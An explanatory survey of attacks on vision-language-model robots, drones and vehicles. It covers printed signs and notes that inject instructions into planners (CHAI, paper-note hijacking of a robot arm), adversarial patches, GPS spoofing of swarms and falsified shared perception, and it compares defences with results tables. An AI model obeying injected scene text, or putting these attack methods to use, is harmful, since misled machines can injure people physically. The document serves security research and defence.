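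Some robots use a separate program to read signs and labels and add the words to a list of observations. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes how text from a printed notice can enter a multi-robot planner this way. The consequences are more serious than in a chatbot, whose mistakes usually have no direct physical effect. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a robot's mistakes can be irreversible and that its defences have very little time to act.

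### False statements, false orders and confusing patterns

A false statement misinforms the machine, as when someone puts the wrong label on a medicine box. Labels are useful evidence, so a robot should still read them but check their claims against another source. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark in which misleading text reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%.

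If a false order comes from a passer-by with no authority over the machine, the machine can disregard it without checking whether anything in it is true. *QuISE* (2026) similarly distinguishes image text that a model takes as evidence from image text that it takes as an instruction.

An adversarial patch contains neither a statement nor an order, so a filter that looks for words will miss it.

Real notices often combine a statement with an order. If a sign reads "Aisle closed, use the next one", a robot could check whether the aisle is closed, but the order to use the next one may or may not come from the warehouse manager.

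### CHAI

Burbano and colleagues presented CHAI ("command hijacking against embodied AI") at a 2026 conference on secure machine learning. They tested misleading signs on three systems. The first is a drone program that chooses the safer of two roofs for an emergency landing. The second, DriveLM, is a driving system that answers a series of questions about images from six cameras before choosing an action. The third, CloudTrack, is a tracking program for drones that finds possible targets and uses a vision-language model to pick the one that matches a description, such as a particular police car.

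Each system ran on GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and on InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller open model. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the system's task and standing instructions and could query the model, but couldn't inspect its internal workings. They designed signs using one set of images and tested them on another. They also printed signs for a small robot car. A second vehicle blocked the car's path, so the right decision was to stop.

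The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. Each trial is one decision about a scene. The images in the first three rows were not used to design the signs.

| Setting | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
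| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL often made the wrong choice even when no sign was present. In the driving test, adding the sign raised its error rate by only 18 percentage points, and the error rates with and without the sign each have a margin of about 15 points. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes without a sign but was much easier to mislead with one, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading ability.

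The robot-car rates appear to be based on photographs taken from the car under different conditions, not on complete drives. The drone test, run in a flight simulator, covered whole encounters. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the safer roof, but with one it landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs.

The researchers compared CHAI with SceneTAP, an earlier method that designs a new sign for each image. On the images used for the design, SceneTAP misled GPT-4o in about 6% of landing trials, compared with 73% for CHAI. The gap was much smaller in the tracking task, at 77% for SceneTAP and 92% for CHAI.

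CHAI doesn't always rely on commands, despite its name. In the published examples, the driving signs give commands, but the landing sign falsely describes a roof as safe and the tracking sign falsely identifies a car. A rule against obeying commands from unknown sources would therefore not cover all three tasks.

The robot car was not necessarily safe even when the model recognised the danger. In one example, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, but then treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to go.

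### Paper notes and a robot arm

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested plainly worded notes without optimising them by computer. They photographed a table with plastic fruit and vegetables, three baskets and a printed note, and asked three models to plan how a robot arm should sort the items. The arm never moved, and each trial was one plan based on one photograph.

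The 20 misleading notes produced the attacker's intended result in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A harmless greeting never produced that result, and notes that resembled ordinary labels had no effect either. Notes written to look like official orders produced the intended result in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the operator had worded the task.

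More detailed instructions from the operator didn't reliably protect the models. When the operator spelled out the full sorting rule, the attack's success rate against Gemini rose from 21.3% to 41.2%. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating a rule provides an explicit instruction for a note to overwrite.

In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so the models had evidently read it and given it too much weight. When an attack on Qwen failed, its explanation usually didn't mention the note. The researchers conclude that Qwen mostly overlooked the notes and might do worse if they were more conspicuous. This interpretation is plausible but uncertain, because a model's explanation isn't a reliable record of how it reached its answer.

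### Printed patches against driving models

In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested computed patches on three research models built for driving. They queried the models without using their internals. In a simulator, they placed patches beside a pedestrian crossing and a highway, then counted the frames in which each model recommended the unsafe action the attacker wanted. They also searched the models' descriptions of the crossing for words referring to pedestrians.

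| Model | Unsafe advice at the crossing | Unsafe advice on the highway | Pedestrian mentioned, no patch | Pedestrian mentioned, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 79.2% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 75.6% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 81.7% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

Without a patch, the models recommended the unsafe action in 4% to 6% of frames. The study reports no comparison with a random pattern.

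The three models connect images to language differently. Dolphins uses image features while generating text, OmniDrive converts them into the language model's format with a small network, and LeapVAD first lists the objects most important for driving. Fernandez and colleagues link these designs to different weaknesses, but the models' ranking changes with the measure. LeapVAD gave unsafe advice least often at the crossing and most often on the highway. OmniDrive had the lowest overall rate but did worst at 10 to 25 metres, where a car has to choose an action.

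LeapVAD's list of important objects probably helped it notice pedestrians, but noticing them wasn't enough. If both crossing rates cover the same frames, it mentioned a pedestrian and still recommended driving on in at least 17% of them. (The word search would also have counted a phrase such as "no pedestrians".)

Fernandez and colleagues didn't test a defence, but they argue that requiring several frames to agree would fail, because the unsafe advice lasted for an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, half a second apart. The highway figures are hard to reconcile with the described set-up. The patch was visible over 80 metres, which a car at 85 km/h covers in 3.4 seconds. That is enough time for only about seven frames, but the average for LeapVAD was 7.8.

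In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose models on 992 photographs of driving scenes. Their patches covered about 1% of each image and were designed to make a model report a stop sign that wasn't there. The patches succeeded in 40.3% of images with GPT-4o, 26.1% with GPT-4.1 and 14.5% with Claude Sonnet 4. Two earlier patch methods succeeded in less than 2% of images with GPT-4o.

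These rates come from digital tests in which the researchers fitted each pattern to a single photograph. When Burbano and colleagues fitted landing signs to individual images, the signs' success rate with GPT-4o fell from 84% on those images to 48% on new ones. Guo and colleagues also photographed printed patches, but in only ten real scenes.

In tests of five defences, blurring the image, compressing it and two other methods left the attack's success rate with GPT-4o between 33% and 39%. PAD, a program that finds and removes patches, reduced the rate to 16.8% with GPT-4o and 7.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.

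Computed patterns don't always transfer to an unfamiliar model. Chang and colleagues altered whole images to control a model they knew completely, and succeeded in up to 94% of misleading cases. The same kind of alteration worked in at most 14% of cases on InternVL3 and 1.3% on GPT-4o. Readable text has an advantage because any model that can read will understand it.

### Filtering text

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defenses against the paper notes: warning the model in its instructions to ignore text in the scene, asking the same model to check its plan in a separate query, and covering all text in the photograph before the model saw it.

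| Model | No defence | Warning | Second check | Text covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Covering the text worked perfectly because the sorting task didn't require any reading, but a robot that fetches medicine needs to read labels, and a car needs to read signs. The researchers also used the same notes with and without each defence, so the results don't show how well the warning or the second check would resist a note written to get past it.

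A more selective filter could cover only suspicious text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, built one for smart glasses, which may tell a blind person whether the path ahead is clear. Attacks using misleading text in the surroundings succeeded in up to 96% of simulated trials and 60% of real-world ones across the 12 models tested. They report that the filter reduced these attacks while leaving the glasses useful. The filter still has to identify malicious notices by their wording, and a forged warning may be worded exactly like a genuine one.

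### Limiting which signs may instruct

Chang and colleagues tried to avoid discarding useful notices by dividing the work among three models. One reads the writing in the scene, another decides whether to follow it or the user, and a third makes the plan. The table shows how often five of the seven models they tested followed each kind of notice.

| Planning model | Misleading, no defence | Misleading, with defence | Helpful, no defence | Helpful, with defence |
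|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 0.7% | 65.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 3.7% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 0.7% | 45.3% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 3.3% | 9.3% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 38.0% |

The defence needs the judge. When Chang and colleagues used only the model that reports the writing, Gemini followed 36.0% of misleading notices and Claude 29.1%, far more than with no defence. A program that only passes the text of signs to a planner may make the planner easier to mislead.

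The percentages fit the study's 250 image-editing cases, so they probably describe image-editing software, not a robot. The helpful notices in those cases were copyright warnings and requests not to change the image. It is easier to tell these from an order to do something else than to tell a real road closure from a fake one.

A stricter approach denies scene text any authority over the task, whatever it says. In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) propose that the operator digitally sign a mission listing the robot's permitted actions, objects and places. The software labels each piece of information with its source. Text from the camera can count as an observation but can't change the destination. The robot carries out an action a only if

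a ∈ Π(s, t) and S(s, a) = 1

where s is the current state of the robot and its surroundings, t is the time, Π is the set of actions the mission allows, and S is a separate safety check that returns 1 for a safe action.

In a preliminary test with two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, the planner followed an injected change of mission in 109 of 240 trials. The authorization check blocked all 109 resulting actions. Chepuri and Srivastava haven't yet tested the design in a full robot simulation.

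Their example is a hospital robot that reads a notice redirecting deliveries from one nurse station to another. The check would block the change whether the notice was forged or genuine, so a real closure would require a new mission from someone with authority. That requirement is reasonable in a hospital, which knows who may give its robots orders. Burbano and colleagues argue that requiring authentication fails on public streets and in disaster zones, where a machine may need to take directions from strangers.

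Signed missions also don't stop false statements that leave the mission unchanged. If a drone has permission to land on whichever roof is safe, a sign could make an unsafe roof seem safe without changing what the drone is allowed to do. The drone would then need the separate safety check to detect people or debris on that roof.

### Checking actions against separate rules

A safety check can block a dangerous instruction without working out whether the sign is genuine. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a method that predicts where an instruction would lead and rejects it if the robot would leave a region of states already proven safe. Such a check could stop the robot car from driving into the vehicle ahead, whatever was written on the sign. Burbano and colleagues didn't test one, so their success rates are for a model whose decisions nothing else checks.

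The check also needs a source of information other than the deceived model. If it relies on that model's report that the road is clear, a rule against driving into obstacles won't stop the vehicle. A collision rule also can't detect a delivery to the wrong room or a drone following the wrong car, because both actions are physically safe.

### Tested models and deployed machines

None of these studies tested the software of a production car or a commercial delivery drone. Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD are research models with public code. Burbano and colleagues put DriveLM's questions to general-purpose models and left models trained for driving to future work. They argue that off-the-shelf models are a realistic choice because some commercial drone controllers can use them. Co-author Alvaro Cardenas says in UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*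 that he expects vision-language models to play a major role in future robots that interact with people.

Much of the evidence comes from older models such as GPT-4o. The newer models tested include GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both released in 2025. In the test by Chang and colleagues, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading notices, but without their defence it also ignored 96% of the helpful ones, even though it could read them. A car that behaved the same way would be hard to hijack with a sign, but it would also drive past a genuine notice that the bridge ahead was closed.

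## Robots that follow and coordinate by sight

Robots that travel in groups have to keep track of one another. *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* (Yeke, Pant and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. A robot can observe its neighbours with cameras or other sensors, or the neighbours can send it their positions by radio. Cameras and other sensors work without a radio link, but anything that changes how a neighbour looks can also change the robot's estimate of its position.

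### From a box in the image to a movement

A robot that follows another usually starts with a detector that draws a box around the machine ahead. If the software has that machine's actual width, it calculates the distance from the width of the box, just as marker software does from the size of a marker in the image. The box's position in the image gives the direction.

The controller compares this distance with the gap it has to keep, d, and speeds up or slows down to correct the difference. If the detector draws a box that is only a fraction s of the correct width, the software estimates a true distance Z as Z ÷ s. The follower therefore settles where Z ÷ s equals d, which is a true distance of s × d. If the boxes are 20% too narrow, a follower set to keep 4 metres away settles at 3.2 metres while its software still estimates 4 metres. Boxes that are too wide make the follower settle too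 far back.

*Vision-Based Leader-Follower Formation Control for Cooperative UAVs in GPS-Degraded Environments* (2026) simulates a drone that follows a single leader using a depth camera. Because the camera measures distance directly, a bounding box of the wrong size should do less harm, but a box in the wrong place makes the drone measure its distance from something other than the leader.

Ordinary errors also vary with the formation. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (Suganda and Hu, 2026) calculates error limits that depend on where the leader appears in the follower's camera view, and uses them to keep the leader in sight. In simulation, robots using these limits held formation more often than robots with one fixed limit. Such limits come from errors in earlier data, and an attacker may cause larger errors.

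Cars face the same problem with vehicles in the next lane. In both scenarios that *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* describes, the attacked car wrongly perceives a neighbouring vehicle cutting in and brakes.

### Missing and false sightings in a drone team

In *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception*, Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani (2025) measured how much bad visual data a small team of robots can tolerate. They flew two real four-rotor drones near a wheeled robot. Each drone detected the wheeled robot, calculated its own position relative to it and sent the result to the other drone over Wi-Fi. The drones used these positions to stay 0.9 metres apart, and only one of them received bad data.

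The attack model covers the effects of an attack but not how an attacker would cause them. The detector may mislabel the ground robot, so the drone gets no position fix from that image. It may draw the box around the robot in the wrong place, which produces a false fix. It may also report so many false boxes that the software slows down. The researchers created these effects by hand and didn't test a printed pattern or any other real image attack.

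Each drone estimates its position with a Kalman filter, a program that predicts the position from the drone's speed and then corrects the prediction with the camera's fix. Leaving out a separate correction for speed, the rule is

new estimate = prediction + (1 − β) × K × (camera fix − prediction)

where K is the weight the filter gives to the camera. β is 1 if the attack has removed the fix and 0 if it hasn't. The attack's success rate per image, p, is the chance that β is 1.

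A system is observable if its measurements over a period are enough to work out its state, which here means the drone's position and velocity. Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani replace this yes-or-no property with a ratio of the information gathered under attack to the information gathered without one. For movement in one direction, an image with a position fix adds 2 + t² to the total, where t is the number of seconds since the period began. An image without a fix adds only 1, from the speed measurement. The expected ratio is therefore

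1 − p × (1 + m) ÷ (2 + m)

where m is the average of t² over the period. Over one second, m is about a third, so a 60% success rate lowers the ratio from 1 to about 0.66. Even a 100% success rate leaves it at 0.43. By then the position is strictly unobservable, because speed alone shows how far the drone has moved but not where it started. The ratio is a reasonable measure of lost information, but a designer shouldn't take a value well above zero as proof that the drone can still find its position.

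The filter is stable if its estimation error does not grow without limit. The researchers judged stability by the uncertainty the filter calculates for itself, which grows when fixes are missing and shrinks when they return. They leave open the theoretical question of which success rates keep the filter stable.

They made 11 flights, some with missing fixes and some without. Where fixes were missing, the gaps were short in some flights and longer in others. The table gives the filter's total uncertainty over the flight and the typical error in the spacing between the drones.

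| Chance of losing a fix | Spacing error, short gaps | Uncertainty, short gaps | Spacing error, longer gaps | Uncertainty, longer gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 cm | 41 | – | – |
| 20% | 8 cm | 57 | 6 cm | 88 |
| 40% | 9 cm | 75 | 10 cm | 213 |
| 60% | 9 cm | 125 | 11 cm | 294 |
| 80% | 10 cm | 232 | 12 cm | 586 |
| 95% | 62 cm | 1,985 | 32 cm | 3,613 |

The team kept its spacing well until the drone was losing almost every fix. With 80% of fixes lost, the spacing error was no more than 12 cm, but at 95% it reached a third to two-thirds of the intended spacing. Longer gaps between fixes always raised the uncertainty more than shorter ones. At 95%, the longer gaps produced the smaller spacing error, but that may be chance because there was only one flight per setting.

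False fixes were harder to notice than missing ones. In four flights with misplaced boxes, the spacing error was 12 to 25 cm, worse than with 80% of fixes missing. Yet the filter's total uncertainty was between 40 and 46, about the same as in the undisturbed flight. A drone can respond to rising uncertainty by slowing down or landing, but false fixes push it off course without that warning. The filter discards fixes too far from its prediction, but in one flight this safeguard failed after about 11 seconds, and the drones drifted well out of position.

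These were real flights, but the team had only two members. A motion-capture system in the room supplied the speed and rotation data that a drone would normally get from its own sensors. Drones outdoors would have less accurate data to fall back on and might cope less well.

### Drones that follow a person

An attacker can also put a misleading pattern on their own drone. Hanfeld and three co-authors introduced these "flying adversarial patches" in a 2023 workshop paper. Later that year, Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues tested them with one real attacking drone and one real victim in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023). The victim was a very small drone that used a publicly available neural network to follow a person. The researchers knew the network's internals.

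Hanfeld and colleagues wanted the victim drone to fly along a path they had chosen. Its average distance from that path was 57 cm when it followed only a person, 47 cm when it saw only the attacking drone, and 34 cm when it saw both. The improvement is modest, since the distance varied by more than 20 cm within each test, and the researchers say the person's own route helped produce the best figure. The printed patch caused so much drag that the attacking drone had to fly slowly. The patch could distract the victim from the person it was following, but the attacker had only rough control over where the victim went.

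By 2026, researchers had fooled commercial products. *FlyTrap*, a study by Xie, Fakih and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference that year, examined attacks that draw a drone dangerously close to the person it is tracking. They tested the attacks on three consumer drones whose software they couldn't inspect, with ten flights for each drone. Each trial in the table is one whole flight.

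| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | – | – | 80% |

At 9 metres a person can catch a drone with a net gun, and at half a metre the drone can crash into whatever the person is holding. Xie and colleagues suspect that the Mini 4 Pro has checks on the tracker's state that the two lighter drones lack. They informed the affected manufacturers before publishing.

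The team also built a drone and used it to test the attack on four research tracking models, with full knowledge of the models. Some versions of the attack brought this drone within half a metre of the person every time. For safety, however, an operator carried it towards the person by hand, so the commercial flights are better evidence of how a drone behaves in the air. All of these tests involved a single drone following a person.

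### How one member's error spreads

In a line of robots that each keep a fixed distance from the one ahead, a mistake by the second robot moves every robot behind it. If it drops back by a metre, so do they. Each still measures the correct gap to the robot in front, so its own checks detect no error.

*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) studies swarms in which every drone broadcasts its position and chooses its own course. The control software adds up a velocity towards the destination, others away from obstacles and neighbours, and others back towards the formation. Designers tune the strength of each so that the drones normally avoid collisions.

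The researchers simulated an attack that gave one drone a false satellite position, not a false visual signal. In one example, five drones approach an obstacle, and the drone on the edge is about to pass it on the right. The false position makes another drone drift to the right, so the formation rule pulls the edge drone the same way. That pull outweighs the push away from the obstacle, and the edge drone hits it. The drone with the false position isn't involved in the crash, which makes the cause hard to trace.

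Yao and colleagues wrote a program that searches for collisions of this kind and ran it on 100 simulated missions for each setting. The table shows the share of missions in which it found one.

| Control method | Position error | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek | 5 m | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Vicsek | 10 m | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Olfati-Saber | 5 m | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Olfati-Saber | 10 m | 75% | 99% | 100% |

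Larger swarms were more vulnerable because they are denser and leave less room to avoid a collision. Many existing defences would miss these errors, since satellite positioning can be a few metres off in normal use. But the percentages come from a search for the worst case. With five Vicsek drones and a 10-metre error, a search that chose drones and timings at random found a collision in only 8% of missions.

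The two control methods failed in different ways. The Vicsek method gives priority to the formation, so drones hit obstacles. The Olfati-Saber method gives priority to avoiding collisions and lets a drone stop when others surround it, but another drone may then fly into it. Giving more weight to avoidance is therefore not enough to prevent crashes.

A wrong visual estimate would enter the same sum of velocities, but it would affect only the drones whose cameras saw the misleading view, whereas a false broadcast reaches every neighbour in range.

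Yeke and colleagues tested false broadcasts on real drones and in two simulators. They describe a ripple effect, in which one robot swerves to avoid a neighbour that isn't at its reported position, and others then swerve to avoid the first. Attacks with only five false messages succeeded 90% to 100% of the time against two collision-avoidance programs. Some attacks herded a robot into an area the attacker had chosen, and others held it in one place.

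These attacks also used no false images. The researchers assumed that the robots had no cameras to check the messages against, because only 0.8% of 32,190 flight logs from drones running PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, showed a vision sensor. Adding a camera to a drone without one would give it a way to catch a neighbour's false report, though it would also give attackers something new to fool.

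### Vehicles that share what they see

In shared perception, vehicles exchange sensor information so that, for example, a car can react to a cyclist hidden behind a lorry. They may send raw readings, the intermediate output of a neural network or a finished list of detected objects. Most of the research uses lidar, so it provides less evidence about cameras. But a check that compares object lists works the same way whichever sensor produced them.

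One dishonest vehicle can make others brake for a nonexistent car or miss a real one. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) found that such attacks succeeded in over 86% of simulated scenarios, and they also carried them out in real-world experiments. When honest vehicles compared their observations, they detected 91.5% of the simulated attacks, with a false alarm rate of 3%.

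That detection rate applies to large changes. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, studied a dishonest vehicle that shifts the reported position of a real car by no more than half a metre per image. Over successive images, these shifts lead the receiving car's software to register a false lane change by the real car. In a driving simulator, this caused needless braking in 75% of scenarios. When the shifts instead concealed that a car really was moving in, the risk of collision rose in 40% of scenarios.

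Five published checks detected fewer than 13% of these attacks. One raises an alarm only if the vehicles' data conflict over an area of more than about 2.7 square metres, and shifting a car slightly creates a smaller conflict than that. Another averages the differences over the whole scene's roughly 140,000 grid points, but the attack alters only about 50 of them. A new check that examines the objects most important for driving detected 58% to 84% of the attacks, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Confirming who sent the data doesn't help, because the vehicle sending false data is a genuine member of the group.

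### Finding an honest group

Some defences look for a set of vehicles that agree. In ROBOSAC, the method that Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Among Us*, proposed, a car first detects objects using only its own sensors. It then adds data from a few randomly chosen teammates. If the result changes too much, it draws another set, and if no set passes, it relies on its own sensors. The chance of drawing at least one fully honest set is

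P = 1 − [1 − (1 − η)ˢ]ᴺ

where η is the share of dishonest teammates, s is the number in each set and N is the number of draws. If 10% are dishonest, five draws are enough to find four honest teammates with 99% probability. If 20% are dishonest, finding five takes up to 12 draws. At 50% it would take 146, far too many for a car that has to update its view 10 to 20 times a second.

The formula also works best for large groups. A car with five teammates, one of them dishonest, can never draw five honest ones. If the share of dishonest teammates is unknown, ROBOSAC starts with the full set and tries smaller sets when that fails. *CP-uniGuard* (2025) describes how to choose the sets without estimating the share beforehand.

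It is hard for a car to check other cars' reports against its own view, because those reports are useful precisely when they show something it can't see. The check has to allow a difference large enough for a newly revealed cyclist, so a small false change can also pass. *GCP* (2025) makes a related criticism of several earlier checks, which can miss subtle changes and generally ignore how the scene develops over time. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) describes a newer method that learns how consistent each pair of vehicles' observations are and gives less weight to those that look hostile.

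The car's own sensor data may also be false. In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore compare each new result with the last one the car accepted. On their scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between successive results is normally about 0.8, but rarely above 0.3 during an attack. When the similarity drops, the software splits the vehicles into two groups, tests each group against the earlier result and records which vehicles were in a group that passed.

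The pass rate also indicates roughly how many vehicles are dishonest. If there are k of them, a random group has about a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of being fully honest, so a pass rate of one in four suggests two dishonest vehicles. The method needed about 2.5 tests per image and restored detection precision to 79.4–86.9% of its pre-attack level. It allows for any number of dishonest vehicles as long as at least one vehicle is honest, which is a much weaker assumption than an honest majority. But it assumes that the same vehicles stay dishonest and that the first result is correct. A gradual shift like the one Zhang, Zhang and Mao studied might pass, because each result would closely resemble the one before.

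### When a check blames an honest vehicle

All these checks treat disagreement as a sign of dishonesty, but honest vehicles can disagree because they see the same object from different sides. In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) exploited this without sending any messages, by using an object that lidar detects from some directions and misses from others. When one honest vehicle misses the object and the others report it, the check flags the vehicle that missed it as dishonest.

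The table shows how often three published checks penalised the honest vehicle in simulated driving data, using the strongest result against each. A trial is a sequence of ten images for MATE and a single image for the others. The proposed fix, TrustReflect, makes each vehicle first run the check on its own data and exclude doubtful areas from the trust scores.

| Check | No attack | Attack | No attack, with fix | Attack, with fix |
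|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATE | 12.9% | 87.8% | 9.5% | 28.6% |
| MADE | 9.9% | 52.1% | 6.8% | 9.2% |
| LUCIA | 36.6% | 57.5% | 10.9% | 10.3% |

The column without an attack matters because LUCIA penalised an honest vehicle more than a third of the time even when nothing was wrong. Liu and colleagues found that the checks most sensitive to a single false object were generally also the easiest to turn against an honest vehicle. Smoothing out small differences made checks more resistant to this attack, but also less likely to catch a false report about one car.

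Losing an honest member also makes the group see less. The attack lowered average precision, a standard detection score, by up to 6 percentage points. Excluding the vehicle from every image would have lowered it by 5 to 11 points, depending on the system. The attack required full knowledge of the detection model and the check. Its designers built full-size prototypes and confirmed with a real lidar that the objects looked different from different sides, but they tested only with parked vehicles, not with a real group of cars driving past.

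## Detecting manipulated images and proving limits on a patch's effect

Vehicles that share data can compare their reports, but a car driving alone has to judge its own camera images. Most defences that use only those images target adversarial patches. Some change how the network learns, while others search each image for a patch or compare several images. A few come with a mathematical proof, which holds only for patches up to a stated size.

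### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training adds attacked images, labelled with the right answers, to the material a network learns from. The training program searches for the change to each image that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the network to reduce that error:

minimise over θ: E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's internal values, x is an image, y is the correct answer and δ is a change within set limits. L is the network's error, and E is the average over the training images.

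Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, used this method to protect object detectors. They put small patches on about half the objects in the training images and added faint noise across each whole image. They tested the detectors on pictures of people, not signs, using attacks designed with full knowledge of the trained network. Against a well-known patch, the average precision of Faster R-CNN rose from 37.3 to 77.6 out of 100. On unaltered photographs, it fell from 96.2 to 95.4. Training took about as much computing as usual, and the detector needs no extra step when it runs.

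*IPG* (2025) warns that a network trained this way may resist only the kinds of patch it has seen. When Li and colleagues trained with patches alone, the detector scored 35.4 against the well-known patch, no better than without any defence. Adding the faint noise raised the score to 72.8, and choosing better which parts of each patch to use raised it to 77.6. A detector trained with the full method scored 60.2 against clothing covered in a computed pattern, which it had never seen in training, while an undefended detector scored 0.2. The benefit was smaller with another detector, FCOS, whose score against the well-known patch rose only from 53.9 to 58.0.

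### Finding and covering patches

Another approach is to look for a patch in each image and blank it out before the detector runs. Some programs find patches with a second neural network trained on examples of them. Others look for traits typical of patches, such as unusually dense detail, or for areas that differ from what a model has learned about clean images.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine defence programs on pictures of people, using 94 patches designed to fool 11 detectors. Without a defence, the detectors' average score was 30.7. NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard each raised it to about 76. A camera recording 20 images a second leaves only 50 milliseconds to process each one, but NutNet took 71 milliseconds per image and PAD about 30 seconds. SAC, the fastest, took 44 milliseconds but raised the score only to 60.9.

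Patches that look like ordinary pictures were harder to find. Against two of them, none of six programs raised the score by more than 14 points, while gains against other patches reached 43 points. The natural-looking patches also did less damage, as undefended detectors still scored above 70 against them. When Zheng and colleagues retrained three of the programs on a wider range of patches, their scores rose by an average of 15 points. In photographs of printed patches, many of the other programs did better than PAD, which tended to mistake people for patches and cover them up.

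Results for people don't necessarily carry over to signs. Ma and colleagues tested three of the same programs against their artwork-like counterfeit signs. The attack succeeded 83% of the time with NAPGuard, 58% with SAC and 44% with NutNet. But with NutNet, which had the best average score for protecting people, the sign reader detected only 4% of genuine signs, compared with 97% with NAPGuard. Ma and colleagues explain that their patterns differ so little from real signs that a program tends to cover both or neither.

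### Attackers who know the defence

In an adaptive attack, someone who knows how a defence works designs a patch to get past it. A defence that looks for one telltale trait fails if a patch can work without that trait. Zheng and colleagues tested several defences on Faster R-CNN, mainly with patches that weren't designed to get past them. Li and colleagues also tested several defences on Faster R-CNN, but with adaptive patches.

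| Defence | Score against ordinary patches (Zheng and colleagues) | Score against an adaptive patch (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 37.3 |
| LGS | 80.6 | 24.1 |
| NAPGuard | 85.8 | 47.0 |
| SAC | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| Jedi | 68.1 | 64.4 |
| PBCAT training | – | 77.6 |

The patches differed between the studies, so each score is best compared with the undefended score in its own column. LGS, which smooths areas where the pixels change abruptly, worked very well against ordinary patches, but against the adaptive patch it was worse than no defence. NAPGuard lost most of its advantage. Jedi, which looks for dense detail, held up much better. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because a patch without dense detail is also weaker.

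In separate adaptive tests, Zheng and colleagues found that PAD stayed largely effective but SAC was easy to bypass. However, SAC still added 20 points in the test by Li and colleagues. Attackers differ in skill and effort, so a defence that survives one adaptive attack may fail against another.

### Comparing images over time and with the scene

A patch that suddenly hides an object also makes the detector's output change abruptly. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) presents ADAV, a program that compares the detector's output for the current image with its output for an earlier one. ADAV runs a slower second stage only if the two differ too much, which avoids most of the delay and leaves ordinary images alone. But the comparison can't detect stickers that have hidden a stop sign since the sign first came into view, because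 the earlier output didn't include the sign either.

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, also compare images from different cameras. Their detector checks two successive images from each of three cameras with overlapping views, and does not need access to the driving software. They tested it in a simulator against blur, electrical interference and false objects inserted into the images. These attacks reduced the driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, by up to 99%. The detector identified the attacks more accurately than earlier methods and needed less computing.

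Sahu and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks may require too much computing to be practical in real time, but an attacker can compute a printed patch in advance. The patch would also look much the same to neighbouring cameras and in successive images, so it wouldn't produce the inconsistencies this detector is designed to find.

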